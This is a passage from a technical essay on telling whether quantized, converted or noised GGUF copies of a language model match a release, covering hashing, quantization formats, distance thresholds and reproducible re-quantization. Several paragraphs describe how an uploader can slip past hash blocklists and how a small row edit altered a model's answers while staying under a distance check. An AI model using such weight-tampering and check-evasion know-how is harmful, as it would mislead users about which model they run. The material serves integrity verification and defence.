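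If the user leaves the choice to the script, it picks FP16 if the first tensor is in FP16, and BF16 otherwise. It ignores the format stated in the model's configuration file because, according to a comment, "some finetunes lie". For the example release it would pick BF16, which avoids losing small weights. For the same reason, BF16 is the better choice for anyone who wants others to be able to match a GGUF copy to its source.

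Adil and Aamir note that in Llama-type models, the script also reorders the rows of the query and key matrices, which the network uses to decide which earlier words matter for the current one. It does this because Hugging Face's code and llama.cpp encode word positions differently. Both rotate pairs of numbers by an angle that depends on the position, but Hugging Face's code pairs each row in the first half of a block with one in the second half, while llama.cpp pairs neighbouring rows. In a block of eight rows, the converter changes the order 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 to 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3, 7. The results don't change, because the query and key rows move in the same way.

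The reordering loses no data, but it changes the hash of two matrices in every layer. Anyone can reverse it using the number of attention heads, which the converter writes into the GGUF metadata. Adil and Aamir's tool has to undo the reordering before comparing a GGUF copy with its source.

Layers in a mixture-of-experts model contain several parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a release may store each expert's matrices as separate tensors. The converter stacks the corresponding matrices of all experts in a layer into one three-dimensional tensor. A canonical hash therefore needs another rule, either to split the stack or to stack the original tensors, so that both versions match.

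PyTorch's `stack` and `cat` functions "don't do the same thing", according to a llama.cpp commit message about a fix to the stacking code. Given eight matrices of 1,000 rows and 500 columns, `stack` makes a tensor of shape 8 × 1,000 × 500, while `cat` normally makes a matrix of 8,000 rows and 500 columns. Both results contain the same bytes in the same order, so their hashes will differ only if the hash includes the shape.

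These rules depend on the version of the converter. For Mamba-2, a different kind of network, llama.cpp's developers later rearranged some tensors, which made existing GGUF files incompatible. People therefore have to use the same version of the rules for their canonical hashes to match, and anyone who publishes a hash should state which version they used. Adil and Aamir froze and versioned the constants in their tool because changing any of them would invalidate every measurement they had stored.

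### Should all versions share one identifier?

In July 2024, llama.cpp's developers discussed whether to give every GGUF file an identifier based on its tensors. GGUF metadata has an optional entry, `general.uuid`, for a UUID, a standard 128-bit identifier. A developer proposed that the converter fill in this entry if it was missing. In the pull request *convert-\*.py*, mofosyne (2024) suggested computing the UUID from the tensor data, so that anyone who repeated the conversion would get the same one. gguf-hash can already compute such a UUID. It runs SHA-1 over a fixed 16-byte prefix and all the tensor data, keeps the first 16 bytes of the result, and overwrites six bits to mark the type of UUID.

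mofosyne warned from the start that the method would not recognise the same model quantized in different ways. Another developer, compilade, asked if it should. Should a model have the same UUID in FP32, FP16, BF16 and Q8_0 (an 8-bit quantized format)? And should llama-quantize, llama.cpp's separate program for quantizing GGUF files, leave the UUID as it is? compilade thought that it should, but doubted that this was consistent with hashing the output.

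A user can make a Q8_0 file by converting the release directly, or by converting it to FP32 first and then running llama-quantize. compilade wanted both routes to remain equivalent. But under the proposal, the direct route would compute the UUID from the Q8_0 data, while on the other route the converter would compute it from the FP32 data and llama-quantize would copy it. Two files with the same tensors would then have different UUIDs, and because the UUID is part of the metadata, their file hashes would differ too.

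mofosyne considered copying the UUID whenever someone converts a model, and creating a new one only for a model that someone has trained from scratch, fine-tuned or merged. But there was an argument on the other side. Reducing the precision changes a model's responses, so the smaller version is "still a distinct model" even though it comes from a single parent. mofosyne hoped that people could eventually use the identifiers to draw a family tree of models, with the reduced versions as its leaves. GGUF also has a separate entry for the UUID of the source model, which could record the connection without giving both files the same identifier.

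I'd separate two uses here that the thread tends to run together.

A single UUID can't identify both the contents and the origin of a Q8_0 copy. Quantization changes the weights, so an identifier for the file's contents has to change, while an identifier for its origin has to stay the same.

compilade also had a practical objection. The converter normally reads each tensor only when it is about to write it, which saves memory. But a GGUF file has its metadata at the front, so the converter would have to know the UUID before writing any weights. The proposed code would therefore load and convert every tensor, and keep them all in memory, before it wrote anything. compilade expected this to be most noticeable for BF16 and mixture-of-experts models, and asked for proof that memory use wouldn't rise.

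As an alternative, compilade suggested hashing the source tensors before conversion. The computer can read these from disk as needed, without holding them all in memory. The UUID would then show where a model came from, so llama-quantize could leave it unchanged, and both routes to Q8_0 would give the same UUID. But the converter would have to read the whole source twice, which could double the conversion time on computers with little memory.

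mofosyne found that converting the source tensors to FP32 before hashing gave a different UUID from hashing them in their original format. compilade replied that this was normal, since the hash function received different bits. So even a source hash needs a rule about number formats, or the release and its FP32 copy will count as two sources.

A source hash is also harder to check. Someone who has only the Q8_0 file can't recompute it, because that file doesn't contain the original weights. They have to trust the metadata, which anyone can edit.

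mofosyne leaned towards a simpler solution, in which developers would generate a random UUID when they published a model and converters would copy it. compilade agreed that this would be ideal but thought it very hard to enforce, and expected large developers such as Meta and Mistral to ignore it. Mistral's mamba-codestral-7B-v0.1, compilade pointed out, had come out without even the standard configuration file. Taking file hashes from Hugging Face's version-control records would avoid the extra reading, but the PyTorch and safetensors versions of a model would then get different identifiers.

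In November 2024 mofosyne closed the request unmerged, having found no good justification for the feature given the potential problems with automatic UUIDs, and concluded that they should be optional.

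## Nearly identical numbers, after quantization or added noise

The 4-bit and noisy copies of the release don't match any of the original tensor hashes because their numbers have changed. But each number is still close to the original, much closer than the corresponding number in an unrelated model. "The same model" could therefore mean that the weights differ by less than some fixed amount.

Here, two models are nearly identical if their tensors have the same names and shapes and the distance between their weights is below a chosen threshold. A difference of 0.001 matters much more in a tensor whose weights stay within ±0.002 than in one whose weights range over ±0.1. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) therefore divides each difference by σ, the standard deviation of the tensor's weights. The differences can then be combined, for example by taking the largest, counting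 those above 0.1σ, or taking the root mean square (the square root of the average squared difference).

### How quantization stores a block

A quantizer cuts each tensor into blocks of neighbouring weights. Take a block of four weights, 0.12, −0.33, 0.07 and 0.70, and suppose each may use 4 bits. A simple quantizer works as follows:

1. Find the weight with the largest magnitude, 0.70, and divide it by 7. The result, 0.1, is the scale that the whole block shares.
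2. Divide every weight by the scale, which gives 1.2, −3.3, 0.7 and 7.
3. Round to whole numbers. The codes are 1, −3, 1 and 7.
4. Add 8 to each code so that none is negative (9, 5, 9 and 15), and pack two codes into each byte.
5. Write the scale as an FP16 number, followed by the packed codes.

To use the block, a program multiplies each code by the scale and gets 0.1, −0.3, 0.1 and 0.7. The weights 0.12 and 0.07 have both become 0.1, and nothing in the file shows which was larger.

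The next table shows the effect of changing one weight slightly before quantizing. The bytes follow llama.cpp's packing order, in which each byte holds one code from the first half of the block and one from the second.

| Block | Scale | Codes | Stored bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12, −0.33, 0.07, 0.70 | 0.1 | 1, −3, 1, 7 | 66 2E 99 F5 |
| **0.13**, −0.33, 0.07, 0.70 | 0.1 | 1, −3, 1, 7 | 66 2E 99 F5 |
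| 0.12, −0.33, 0.07, **0.71** | 0.1014 | 1, −3, 1, 7 | **7E** 2E 99 F5 |

The first weight can lie anywhere between 0.05 and 0.15 without changing any bytes. Changing the last weight from 0.70 to 0.71 changes the scale and therefore all four reconstructed weights. The second reconstructed weight goes from −0.300 to −0.304, although its original value is still −0.33. Because the scale is rounded to FP16, small changes to the largest weight can leave it the same, but only within a range about 0.0004 wide.

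Quantizing the noisy copy doesn't give the same file as quantizing the release. Suppose the noise moves only one weight in a million to a neighbouring BF16 value. In a model with 7 billion weights, that is 7,000 weights, and with 32 weights to a block, about 220 of them will be the largest in their block. Nearly all of those will change their block's scale, because BF16 steps are coarser than the steps of an FP16 scale.

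### From Q8_0 to the k-quants

llama.cpp's Q8_0 format works much like the example. According to *ggml quants*, the source code of its quantizer, each block has 32 weights, and the scale is the largest magnitude divided by 127. The codes run from −127 to 127. A block takes up 34 bytes, or 8.5 bits per weight.

Q4_0 also uses blocks of 32, but with 4-bit codes from −8 to 7. The scale is the weight with the largest absolute value, sign included, divided by −8, so it is negative when that weight is positive. This uses all 16 codes, while the simple method above never uses −8.

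The k-quants are a later family of formats that group 256 weights into a superblock. In Q4_K, a superblock contains eight blocks of 32 weights. Each block has a scale and a minimum, and its codes run from 0, which stands for the minimum, to 15. The file stores the scales and minimums as 6-bit numbers, which a program multiplies by the superblock's two FP16 values. A superblock takes up 144 bytes, according to the documentation of rlx_gguf, a separate GGUF library. That is 4.5 bits per weight, the same as Q4_0.

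Dividing a block's range into 15 equal steps rarely gives the smallest error, so the Q4_K quantizer searches for a better scale by trying 21 candidates. For each one, it rounds the weights to codes, then uses least squares to find the scale and minimum that best fit those codes. It keeps the result with the smallest total error, counting errors in large weights more heavily. After rounding the eight scales and minimums to 6 bits, it recalculates all the codes.

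A small change to one weight can therefore have wider effects than in Q8_0. It can change which candidate the search selects. If it alters the largest scale in the superblock, the quantizer measures the other seven scales against a new value, and any of the 256 weights may end up slightly different.

### Importance matrices, GPTQ and AWQ

Some rounding errors matter more than others. A row of a matrix turns inputs a₁, a₂, … into the output w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …, so an error e in one weight changes the output by e times that weight's input. If the inputs vary independently around zero, the average squared error of the output is

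e₁² × (average of a₁²) + e₂² × (average of a₂²) + …

An error in a weight hardly matters if that weight's input is usually near zero. To account for this, llama.cpp can run the model on a sample text and record the squared inputs in an importance matrix, or imatrix. When the quantizer has this matrix, it counts errors more heavily where the squared inputs are larger, and for Q4_K it tries 37 candidate scales.

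The effect shows up even in the block of four. The next table gives the results of applying different rules to that block, using a simplified Q4_K search that weights all errors equally unless otherwise stated and doesn't round the scale or minimum.

| Rule | Scale | Codes | Reconstructed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple method | 0.1 | 1, −3, 1, 7 | 0.100, −0.300, 0.100, 0.700 |
| Q8_0 | 0.0055 | 22, −60, 13, 127 | 0.121, −0.331, 0.072, 0.700 |
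| Q4_0 | −0.0875 | −1, 4, −1, −8 | 0.088, −0.350, 0.088, 0.700 |
| Q4_K search | 0.0688, minimum −0.341 | 7, 0, 6, 15 | 0.140, −0.341, 0.071, 0.690 |
| Q4_K search, first error counts four times | 0.0732, minimum −0.318 | 6, 0, 5, 14 | 0.121, −0.318, 0.048, 0.706 |

Giving the first weight more importance brings its reconstructed value from 0.140 to 0.121, close to the original 0.12. The third weight's reconstructed value becomes less accurate as a result, moving from 0.071 to 0.048. Three of the four codes change, although the original weights are the same in both rows.

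The matrix depends on the sample text, which the user chooses. According to llama.cpp's documentation, the user can also skip the start of the text, limit how much of it the program reads, combine matrices from several runs, and decide whether to collect data for the output tensor. Two people who quantize the same release with different texts will very likely get different k-quant files.

GPTQ and AWQ, two methods common outside llama.cpp, also use sample text. GPTQ quantizes a matrix column by column and adjusts the remaining columns to make up for the errors so far. If a weight of 0.12 becomes 0.10, and the next weight usually receives the same input, GPTQ can add the missing 0.02 to that next weight to keep the weighted sum about the same.

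Before quantizing, AWQ multiplies the weights in the columns with the largest inputs by a factor. When the model runs, the matching inputs are divided by the same factor, which cancels the change except for the rounding. For example, at a scale of 0.1, a weight of 0.07 rounds to 0.1, an error of 0.03. If the weight is first doubled to 0.14, it still rounds to 0.1, but this acts as 0.05 because the input is halved, so the error falls to 0.02. The methods can also be combined. Qwen, a developer of open models, suggests using AWQ's scales or an importance matrix when llama.cpp's standard quantization loses too much accuracy.

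### One release, many correct files

A label such as "4-bit" or even "Q4_K_M" leaves many quantization choices unspecified. Mintlify's description of GGUF lists 32 number types for tensors, 24 of them quantized. One publisher offered 23 quantized versions of a single small model, according to Liu and Tsai.

Q4_K_M is a preset rather than a format for single tensors. It stores most of the large matrices as Q4_K and some in a more precise format. Debian's *llama-quantize*, a manual page for llama.cpp's quantizing program, lists options that turn off such mixtures, leave the output tensor unchanged, or set the format of particular tensors. Choosing between just two formats for each of 200 matrices would give 2^200, or about 10^60, possible combinations.

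The quantizer also changes over time. *Quantization improvements for k_quants* (ikawrakow, 2023) introduced a new way to search for the scale but kept the format names. The commit history shows that Q5_K went back to the older search and then returned to the new one. The old call remains in the source code as a comment above the line that replaced it. People who quantized the same model with the same preset before and after that change could get different files. Many people don't choose which version of the quantizer they use. Hugging Face hosts an online quantizer that, according to llama.cpp's documentation, picks up the latest llama.cpp code every six hours.

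Other programs can write the same formats with their own searches. rlx_gguf produces exactly the same bytes as llama.cpp for Q8_0, Q4_0 and three other older formats. For the k-quants it uses a simpler search, so its files are valid but slightly less accurate. No specification defines a correct search, because loading a file requires only the scales, minimums and codes. Even the same version of llama.cpp can produce different k-quants when compiled for different machines.

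The tensors in the two 4-bit copies of the release will very probably match if both people used Q4_0. If they used Q4_K_M, a match requires the same version, mixture of formats and importance matrix, and builds of the program that round in the same way.

### Does the intermediate file matter?

Before quantizing, people usually convert a release to a GGUF file in FP32, FP16 or BF16. bartowski, who publishes quantized models on Hugging Face, tested whether the choice matters. bartowski converted Mistral Nemo Instruct 2407 to both FP32 and FP16, computed an importance matrix from each file, and quantized both files to Q8_0 and Q4_K_M. The next table gives each file's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text.

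| | From FP32 | From FP16 |
|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 6.344932 | 6.344932 |
| Q4_K_M | 6.445459 | 6.445574 |

The two Q8_0 files had identical scores on every measure, to six decimal places, but different SHA-256 hashes and slightly different sizes. The two Q4_K_M files had slightly different scores, and neither was better on every measure.

The two files probably have identical Q8_0 weights and differ only in their metadata. A Q8_0 tensor's size depends only on how many weights it has, so the tensors can't account for the difference in file size. llama.cpp's *quantize.cpp* defines metadata entries for the importance matrix's file name and sample text, which could well differ between the two files. Comparing tensor hashes would have shown whether the weights were identical, but bartowski reported only file hashes.

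The arithmetic of Q8_0 also suggests that the weights match. As someone replying to bartowski pointed out, weights originally in BF16 lose little or nothing when converted to either intermediate format. The FP16 conversion can change tiny weights, but Q8_0 gives them the code 0 whether or not they changed, unless every weight in their block is below about 0.002. Such a block would practically never occur in weights with a standard deviation of 0.02.

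The same person thought that rounding errors during quantization explained the difference between the Q4_K_M files. The importance matrices seem a likelier cause, because bartowski made one from each intermediate and Q8_0 doesn't use them. Very small differences in a matrix can change the quantized file. When Liu and Tsai recomputed one for another model, its values were typically off by about 0.0055%, and 141 of 335 tensors changed.

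bartowski didn't test a BF16 intermediate. But llama.cpp's quantizing functions take FP32 numbers as input, and BF16 widens to FP32 exactly. For a BF16 release, a BF16 intermediate should therefore give the same result as an FP32 one if the importance matrix is the same. Someone comparing tensor hashes of Q8_0 files can mostly ignore the choice of intermediate, but for k-quants they need to know which matrix the publisher used.

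### Too many noisy copies to list

A host could quantize a release in the most popular ways and add the resulting hashes to its blocklist. This wouldn't work for noise, because there are too many possible files to hash. Choosing whether to flip the last bit of each of n weights gives 2^n different files, including the original.

In BF16, flipping the last bit of a typical weight changes its value by less than 1%. If someone picks 40 weights and either flips or keeps the last bit of each, there are about 1.1 trillion possible files, and a list of their SHA-256 hashes would take up 35 terabytes. With 256 weights, which is one-sixteenth of a row in a matrix with 4,096 columns, there are as many possible files as SHA-256 values. With all the weights in a 7-billion-weight model, the number of possible files has about 2.1 billion digits.

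### Rounding first and hashing afterwards

A natural fix is to round the weights before hashing them, to remove the noise. Everyone would agree on a fixed grid, such as multiples of 0.1, round each weight to the nearest multiple, and hash the results. The example block rounds to 0.1, −0.3, 0.1 and 0.7, and still does if its last weight changes from 0.70 to 0.71. A fixed grid works better here than block quantization because changing one weight can't change the scale used for the others.

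But a tiny change can still give a completely different hash if it moves a number across a rounding boundary. On this grid, 0.1499 rounds to 0.1 and 0.1501 rounds to 0.2. A finer or coarser grid only moves the boundaries.

No cleverer method can avoid this. Suppose a hash never changes as long as no weight moves by more than some small amount ε. Take any two models A and B of the same shape, and let D be the largest difference between corresponding weights. Choose a whole number k that is at least D/ε, and define a chain of models between them:

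M_i = A + (i/k) × (B − A), for i = 0, 1, 2, …, k.

The chain starts at M_0 = A and ends at M_k = B. From one model to the next, no weight changes by more than D/k, which is at most ε. Each model must therefore have the same hash as the one before it, so A and B have the same hash. Since A and B could be any two models of that shape, all such models have the same hash, and it can't be used to tell them apart.

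The proof assumes weights can take any value, but the same argument works for stored weights. BF16 has 65,280 bit patterns for finite numbers. If a hash ignores moves to a neighbouring BF16 value, anyone can turn one model into any other in fewer than 65,280 steps, moving each weight by at most one value per step, without ever changing the hash.

The models on the chain are weighted averages of A and B, and people publish such averages as merged models. The merged copy of the release is the model halfway along the chain. So it isn't enough for a hash to be stable near a few places in this huge space, because people also make models in the gaps between them.

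The underlying problem is that closeness, unlike equality, isn't transitive. If files A and B have the same hash, and B and C do too, then A and C must also have the same hash. But A can be close to B, and B to C, while A and C are further apart than the threshold allows.

A hash that changes only rarely would escape the proof, since the proof is about a hash that never changes. With billions of weights, though, rare changes add up. Suppose noise pushes each weight across a rounding boundary with a probability of only one in a million, independently of the others. For a model with 7 billion weights, the chance that none of them crosses is

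(1 − 0.000001)^7,000,000,000 ≈ e^−7000,

or about 10^−3040. On average 7,000 weights cross, and one is enough to change the hash.

Rounding to a coarser grid doesn't help. The chance that a weight crosses a boundary is roughly the size of the noise divided by the grid spacing, so reducing that chance to one in a million requires a spacing a million times the noise. If the noise is about 0.0001, which is roughly one BF16 step for a typical weight in the release, the spacing would have to be 100. At that spacing, every weight in this or any other model would round to zero.

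### Accepting some misses

One option is to hash far fewer numbers and accept that the hash will sometimes change. Suppose everyone agrees on 20 positions in the model and rounds the weights there to multiples of 0.02, the standard deviation (σ) of the released weights. With noise of 0.0001, each weight has about a 0.5% chance of crossing a rounding boundary, so the hash stays the same about 90% of the time. An unrelated model with the same spread of weights would match by chance about once in 200 billion comparisons.

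The person checking can recover most of the missed matches. If one of the 20 weights lies very close to a rounding boundary, they round it both ways and look up both hashes. Each additional weight near a boundary doubles the number of hashes, reaching 1,024 with ten such weights, so this works only when the total number of weights is small.

Such a hash may tolerate random noise, but an uploader who knows the 20 positions can avoid a match by moving one weight across its nearest rounding boundary, which is never more than 0.01 away. One change of that size among 7 billion weights will almost never affect the model noticeably. The host could keep the positions secret, but then nobody else could compute the hash. Fine-tuning can also leave all 20 rounded weights unchanged, so a match doesn't rule out further training.

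### Comparing by distance

The other option is to give up exact matching and measure the distance between the two models' weights directly. This tolerates noise, since one weight near a boundary has no special effect. But the person checking needs both models' weights, or at least a sample of them, because a 32-byte hash isn't enough. For the release, a random sample of 10,000 weights would take up 20 kilobytes and usually estimate the root-mean-square distance to within a few percent, although it would miss changes to a handful of weights.

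If the weights follow a bell curve, the ten copies have roughly these root-mean-square distances from the release:

| Copy | Distance from the release |
|---|---|
| Re-saved, resharded, PyTorch checkpoint, cast to FP32 | 0 |
| Cast to FP16, FP16 GGUF | less than 0.0000015σ |
| Noisy, with a typical change of one BF16 step | about 0.005σ |
| 4-bit, using Q4_0 | about 0.08σ |
| Fine-tuned | depends on the training, often small |
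| Merged equally with an unrelated model | about 0.7σ |
| Reordered | about 1.4σ in the tensors affected |

The figure for the FP16 GGUF copy applies only if the person checking has undone the converter's rearrangements. In the 4-bit copy, the largest weight in each block of 32 is typically about 2.3σ, which puts neighbouring Q4_0 codes about 0.29σ apart. Rounding to the nearest code gives an average error of about 0.08σ. Liu and Tsai measured a similar spacing, 0.27σ, in a real model quantized to Q4_K.

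A threshold of 0.1σ would accept the cast, noisy and 4-bit copies and reject the reordered copy and this merged one. It would not always match the two 4-bit copies to each other. If two quantizers make unrelated rounding errors of 0.08σ each, both files are within the threshold of the release but about 0.12σ apart.

The reordered copy is as far from the release as an unrelated model is, because the comparison pairs each weight with one from a different hidden unit. The person checking would have to find the original order before comparing the weights. Fine-tuning can change the weights less than 4-bit rounding does, so a threshold loose enough to accept the 4-bit copy may also accept a fine-tuned copy with new abilities.

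Deliberate changes can also stay below the threshold. Liu and Tsai edited one row of a quantized model with 1.5 billion weights, changing no weight by more than 0.1σ, and the model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". A small distance therefore doesn't rule out tampering, even if it is good evidence that two sets of weights are related.

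## Identity by source and recipe, checked by making the file again

Repeating the quantization can show whether somebody edited a few weights afterward, which the distance between a 4-bit file and its source can't. If a publisher says that a file is the release quantized by a certain version of llama.cpp with certain settings, anyone with the same inputs can run the same program and compare hashes. This check is called re-derivation.

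It rests on a definition that refers to how a file came about. A quantized file Q counts as a copy of model W if Q is the output of a named procedure T applied to W. Liu and Tsai list the inputs of T, which in words are:

Q = T(W, recipe, calibration data, other components; environment)

| Input | What it contains | Example for a 4-bit copy |
|---|---|---|
| W | the full-precision weights that the quantizer reads | a BF16 GGUF file made from the release |
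| Recipe | the number format of each tensor, and any options | Q4_K for most matrices, Q6_K for some |
| Calibration data | the importance matrix, if the publisher used one | a matrix computed from a sample text |
| Other components | tokenizer, chat template, metadata | copied from the GGUF file |
| Environment | version of the quantizer, compiler and its settings, type of processor | llama.cpp build b9222, compiled for x86 |

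The semicolon separates the publisher's choices from the machine that carried them out.

Two of the quantizer's inputs come from earlier steps. The first is the model file, which is usually a 16-bit GGUF conversion of the developer's files. Qwen's instructions for Qwen3-8B, for example, start by running llama.cpp's converter to make Qwen3-8B-F16.gguf. Tracing a 4-bit file back to the developer's release therefore means repeating both the conversion and the quantization. The second input is the importance matrix, which depends on the weights, the sample text and the machine that computed it.

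The definition works only if people agree on which procedures preserve a model's identity. Most people would accept a change of format or a standard quantization and reject fine-tuning or overwriting every weight with zero, yet all four are named procedures applied to W. Re-derivation can't determine which of them should count, because it only shows that a given procedure produced a given file.

### What signatures prove

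Suppose the developer signs the hashes of the release, and a third party publishes a 4-bit copy. The signature proves that the holder of the developer's key approved the original files. A user who downloads only the 4-bit copy has none of those files, so the signature doesn't cover anything they downloaded.

The third party can sign the 4-bit file too. This proves who published it, but a dishonest publisher could quantize the release, change some weights, and still produce a valid signature for the result. Neither this signature nor the one on the original release links the two files. The publisher could add a signed statement that the 4-bit file came from the release, but users would have to trust the publisher until somebody repeated the quantization.

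Developers of ordinary software have the same problem, because users run compiled programs and not the source code that other people have inspected. The Debian project, which maintains a version of Linux, has spent about a decade making its packages reproducible, so that anyone who compiles the source can get the same bytes. More than 96% of the packages in one release now pass this test, according to Liu and Tsai. Much of the work was removing differences in details such as dates and folder names, which don't affect what a program does. Quantized files are harder to reproduce because the weights themselves can differ.

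### How two honest machines write different files

The k-quant quantizer compares the candidate scales for a block by computing the total error of each one. To do this, it repeatedly multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running sum. Some processors have a fused multiply-add instruction that does both operations and rounds only once, at the end. Others round after the multiplication and again after the addition.

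Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. The running sum for one candidate scale is 0.124, and the last weight in the block adds 0.112 × 0.112.

| | Two separate steps | Fused multiply-add |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.012544, rounded to 0.0125 | 0.012544, not rounded |
| Sum before rounding | 0.1365 | 0.136544 |
| Total error | 0.136 | 0.137 |

The sum 0.1365 is a tie, which the usual rule rounds to the even digit. Suppose the best earlier candidate had a total error of 0.137, and the quantizer replaces it only if the new total is smaller. The machine that rounds twice switches to the new scale, while the machine with the fused instruction keeps the old one. Both follow the program correctly, but they store different scales and possibly different codes.

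Real quantizers calculate with about seven significant digits, so comparisons this close are rare. But a model with 7 billion weights has about 219 million blocks of 32 weights, and testing 21 candidates per block takes about 4.6 billion comparisons.

Liu and Tsai measured the effect by running the same version of llama.cpp on two computers, an Apple M4 (arm64) and a Linux machine (x86). They quantized the same FP16 file of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct into four formats. Ten runs of the program on the same machine always gave the same hash. Across the two machines, the Q8_0 files matched, because Q8_0 doesn't search for a scale. The Q4_K_M, Q5_K_M and IQ4_XS (another 4-bit format) files differed, though their metadata was identical. In the Q4_K_M file, 0.22% of the weights differed, typically by 0.014σ.

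The compiler on the Apple machine uses fused multiply-add by default. The x86 program targeted basic x86 processors, which don't have the instruction. The setting `-ffp-contract=off` stops the compiler from fusing the multiply and the add. When the quantizer was compiled with it, all four formats matched on both machines. The perplexity of the Q4_K_M file rose from 10.744 to 10.750, or 0.06%. That difference is about the size of its standard error, so the setting may not affect quality, though Liu and Tsai tested this with only one model, one format and one text.

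The developer of ggufpacker, a tool that packages all the inputs of a quantization so that others can repeat it, had reported the cause before them and in July 2026 proposed the setting to llama.cpp as pull request 25353. In September 2026 the request was still open, according to Liu and Tsai, and llama.cpp's default builds still let the compiler fuse the operations. The changelog of llama_cpp_ex, a library for using llama.cpp from the Elixir programming language, summarises changes up to build b11957, from October 2026, and doesn't mention the setting being adopted. The summary is selective, so this is only weak evidence that llama.cpp hasn't adopted it since.

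llama.cpp did accept a related change in January 2025. By default, its build process could use every instruction available on the machine that compiled it, so different machines produced different programs. bmwiedemann (2025), in *Avoid -march=native when reproducible build is wanted*, added a way to turn this off while working on reproducible packages for openSUSE, another version of Linux. This helps people confirm that they have the same quantizer, but an arm64 program and an x86 program can still choose different scales.

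### How much publishers record

The same publisher's choices may therefore produce several correct files, one for each kind of machine. Someone who repeats the quantization and gets a different hash can draw a conclusion only if they know which kind of machine the publisher used.

Liu and Tsai checked how often publishers provide what is needed to make a file again. Their preprint started with the 200 GGUF repositories with the most downloads on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two contained no GGUF weights, which left 198 repositories from 61 publishers. Liu and Tsai examined one file from each repository, Q4_K_M where possible, and downloaded only its header. A repository passed if the source weights were available, the importance matrix was available if the publisher had used one, and there was a record of both the quantizer's version and the machine or build settings.

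None of the 198 passed. In 148 of them (75%), the source weights and calibration data were obtainable, and only the record of the version and environment was missing. The 148 include cases where the full-precision weights come from the model the repository names as its base. That may be the wrong source for a fine-tuned model, so 148 is an upper limit. If the repository itself has to contain a full-precision GGUF file, the number falls to 111.

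No file could have passed on its metadata alone, because GGUF has no standard field for the quantizer's version or the build settings. Liu and Tsai therefore also searched the model cards, the descriptions that publishers write for their repositories. Nineteen cards included the llama.cpp version, and 18 of those came from two publishers who use a standard template. No card included the compiler, the processor type or the setting for fused multiply-add. Sixty mentioned platforms such as Apple's chips, but only as hardware the model runs well on.

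A file can sometimes also be reproduced when the record is missing, because the person checking can guess the environment and see if the hashes match. Liu and Tsai reproduced at least three of the 198 files this way. They didn't try it on the whole sample, so the true number may be much higher.

### Trying to make the files again

Four of the repositories, all by bartowski, were unusually well documented. Each contained a full-precision GGUF file and the importance matrix, and each model card listed the version of llama.cpp. The models were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and three sizes of Qwen3.5. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce each model's Q4_K_M and Q8_0 files, eight in all. They compared tensor hashes rather than file hashes because llama-quantize writes the importance matrix's location on the publisher's disk into the metadata.

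With only the information on the cards, they reproduced one of the eight files, the Q8_0 file of the 7-billion-weight model. Most of the others matched once they also had the setting for fused multiply-add and the actual recipe. The cards listed "Q4_K_M", but for the Qwen3.5 models bartowski had used a different mix of formats from llama.cpp's preset of that name, keeping some tensors in FP32 and storing others more precisely than the preset would. The next table shows how each input affected the smallest Qwen3.5 model, which has 335 tensors.

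| Build of the quantizer | Tensors matching with llama.cpp's preset | Tensors matching with bartowski's mix |
|---|---|---|
| arm64, default | 140 | 193 |
| arm64 without fused multiply-add, or x86 | 260 | **335** |

A GGUF header lists the format of every tensor, so the mix of formats isn't really secret. Liu and Tsai read the mix from the published file and set the quantizer to use it. This doesn't make the check circular, because the publisher can choose the formats freely but the stored weights still have to match what the quantizer produces from W in those formats.

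With both inputs supplied, seven of the eight files matched on x86 and five of eight on arm64. In two of the arm64 failures, the Q8_0 files of the two smaller Qwen3.5 models, only one tensor differed per file. Some blocks in those tensors contain only zeros, so their scale is also zero, and dividing zero by zero is undefined. The two processor types store different codes for these blocks. Multiplying either set of codes by the scale gives zero, so the weights are numerically equal and only the hash differs.

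The Q4_K_M file of the 7-billion-weight model did not match on either type of machine. bartowski had made it with an older version of llama.cpp, whose quantizer uses whatever instructions the compiling machine supports. Liu and Tsai tried six builds, and the best reproduced 170 of 339 tensors. A smaller model quantized with the same old version behaved similarly. Four rebuilds on two machines gave three different files, all of them correct, but none matched the published file.

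The recipe mattered across the whole range of formats. bartowski published the smallest Qwen3.5 model in 23 quantized versions. Liu and Tsai reproduced none of them using the format named on the card, but reproduced all 23 on x86 using the mix taken from each file's header. Using the published mix also raised the number of matching tensors in IBM's granite-4.2-3b from 263 to all 363.

For one model, they also repeated the earlier step, converting the developer's safetensors files to FP16 GGUF with the converter version that bartowski had named. The result matched the published file bit for bit. A newer converter produced the same tensors but different metadata. So at least in this case, the difficulty was in quantization, not conversion.

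These results come from one publisher who documents more than most, and from models of at most 7 billion weights. They show that exact reproduction is practical for recent llama.cpp files when somebody supplies the inputs, but not how well it would work for the other 194 repositories.

### The importance matrix has to come from the publisher

bartowski's card for the smallest Qwen3.5 model links to the sample text behind its importance matrix, so in principle anyone can compute the matrix again. Liu and Tsai did so with the same text, the same weights and the stated version of llama.cpp. The new matrix had the same 186 entries, computed from the same number of text pieces, but not one entry had exactly the same values. These are the tiny differences mentioned earlier, which were enough to change many of the quantized tensors.

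Turning off fused multiply-add did not change the matrix on the arm64 machine. The likely cause of the mismatch is the order of addition. Computing an importance matrix means running the model and adding up a very large number of squared values, with rounding after each addition. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is lost to rounding, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. *Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes how programs for graphics cards change this order with the size of the task and the number of cards. The matrices Liu and Tsai computed on arm64 and x86 machines differed from each other and from the published matrix, which bartowski presumably computed on another kind of hardware.

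A publisher who wants others to be able to check a file therefore has to release the matrix, not just the sample text.

### When the hashes differ

If only one file can be correct, making the file again and comparing hashes detects tampering far better than a distance threshold does, because changing one weight by the smallest possible step changes the hash.

If several files can be correct and the publisher's environment is unknown, the person checking can only measure how far the published weights are from those of a rebuilt file. Liu and Tsai tested how much tampering this would miss. They compared Q4_K weights from different honest builds and found that between 0.018% and 0.19% of the weights differed by more than 0.1σ. To avoid ever rejecting an honest file, a check must allow 0.19% of the weights to differ by that much. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, it would then miss about two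 million edits of one quantization step each, provided that they are spread evenly. If the person checking knows which two builds are involved but can't run the publisher's, the number falls to about 200,000. In both cases, a carefully chosen edit to a single row can go undetected, as in the example with "hot".

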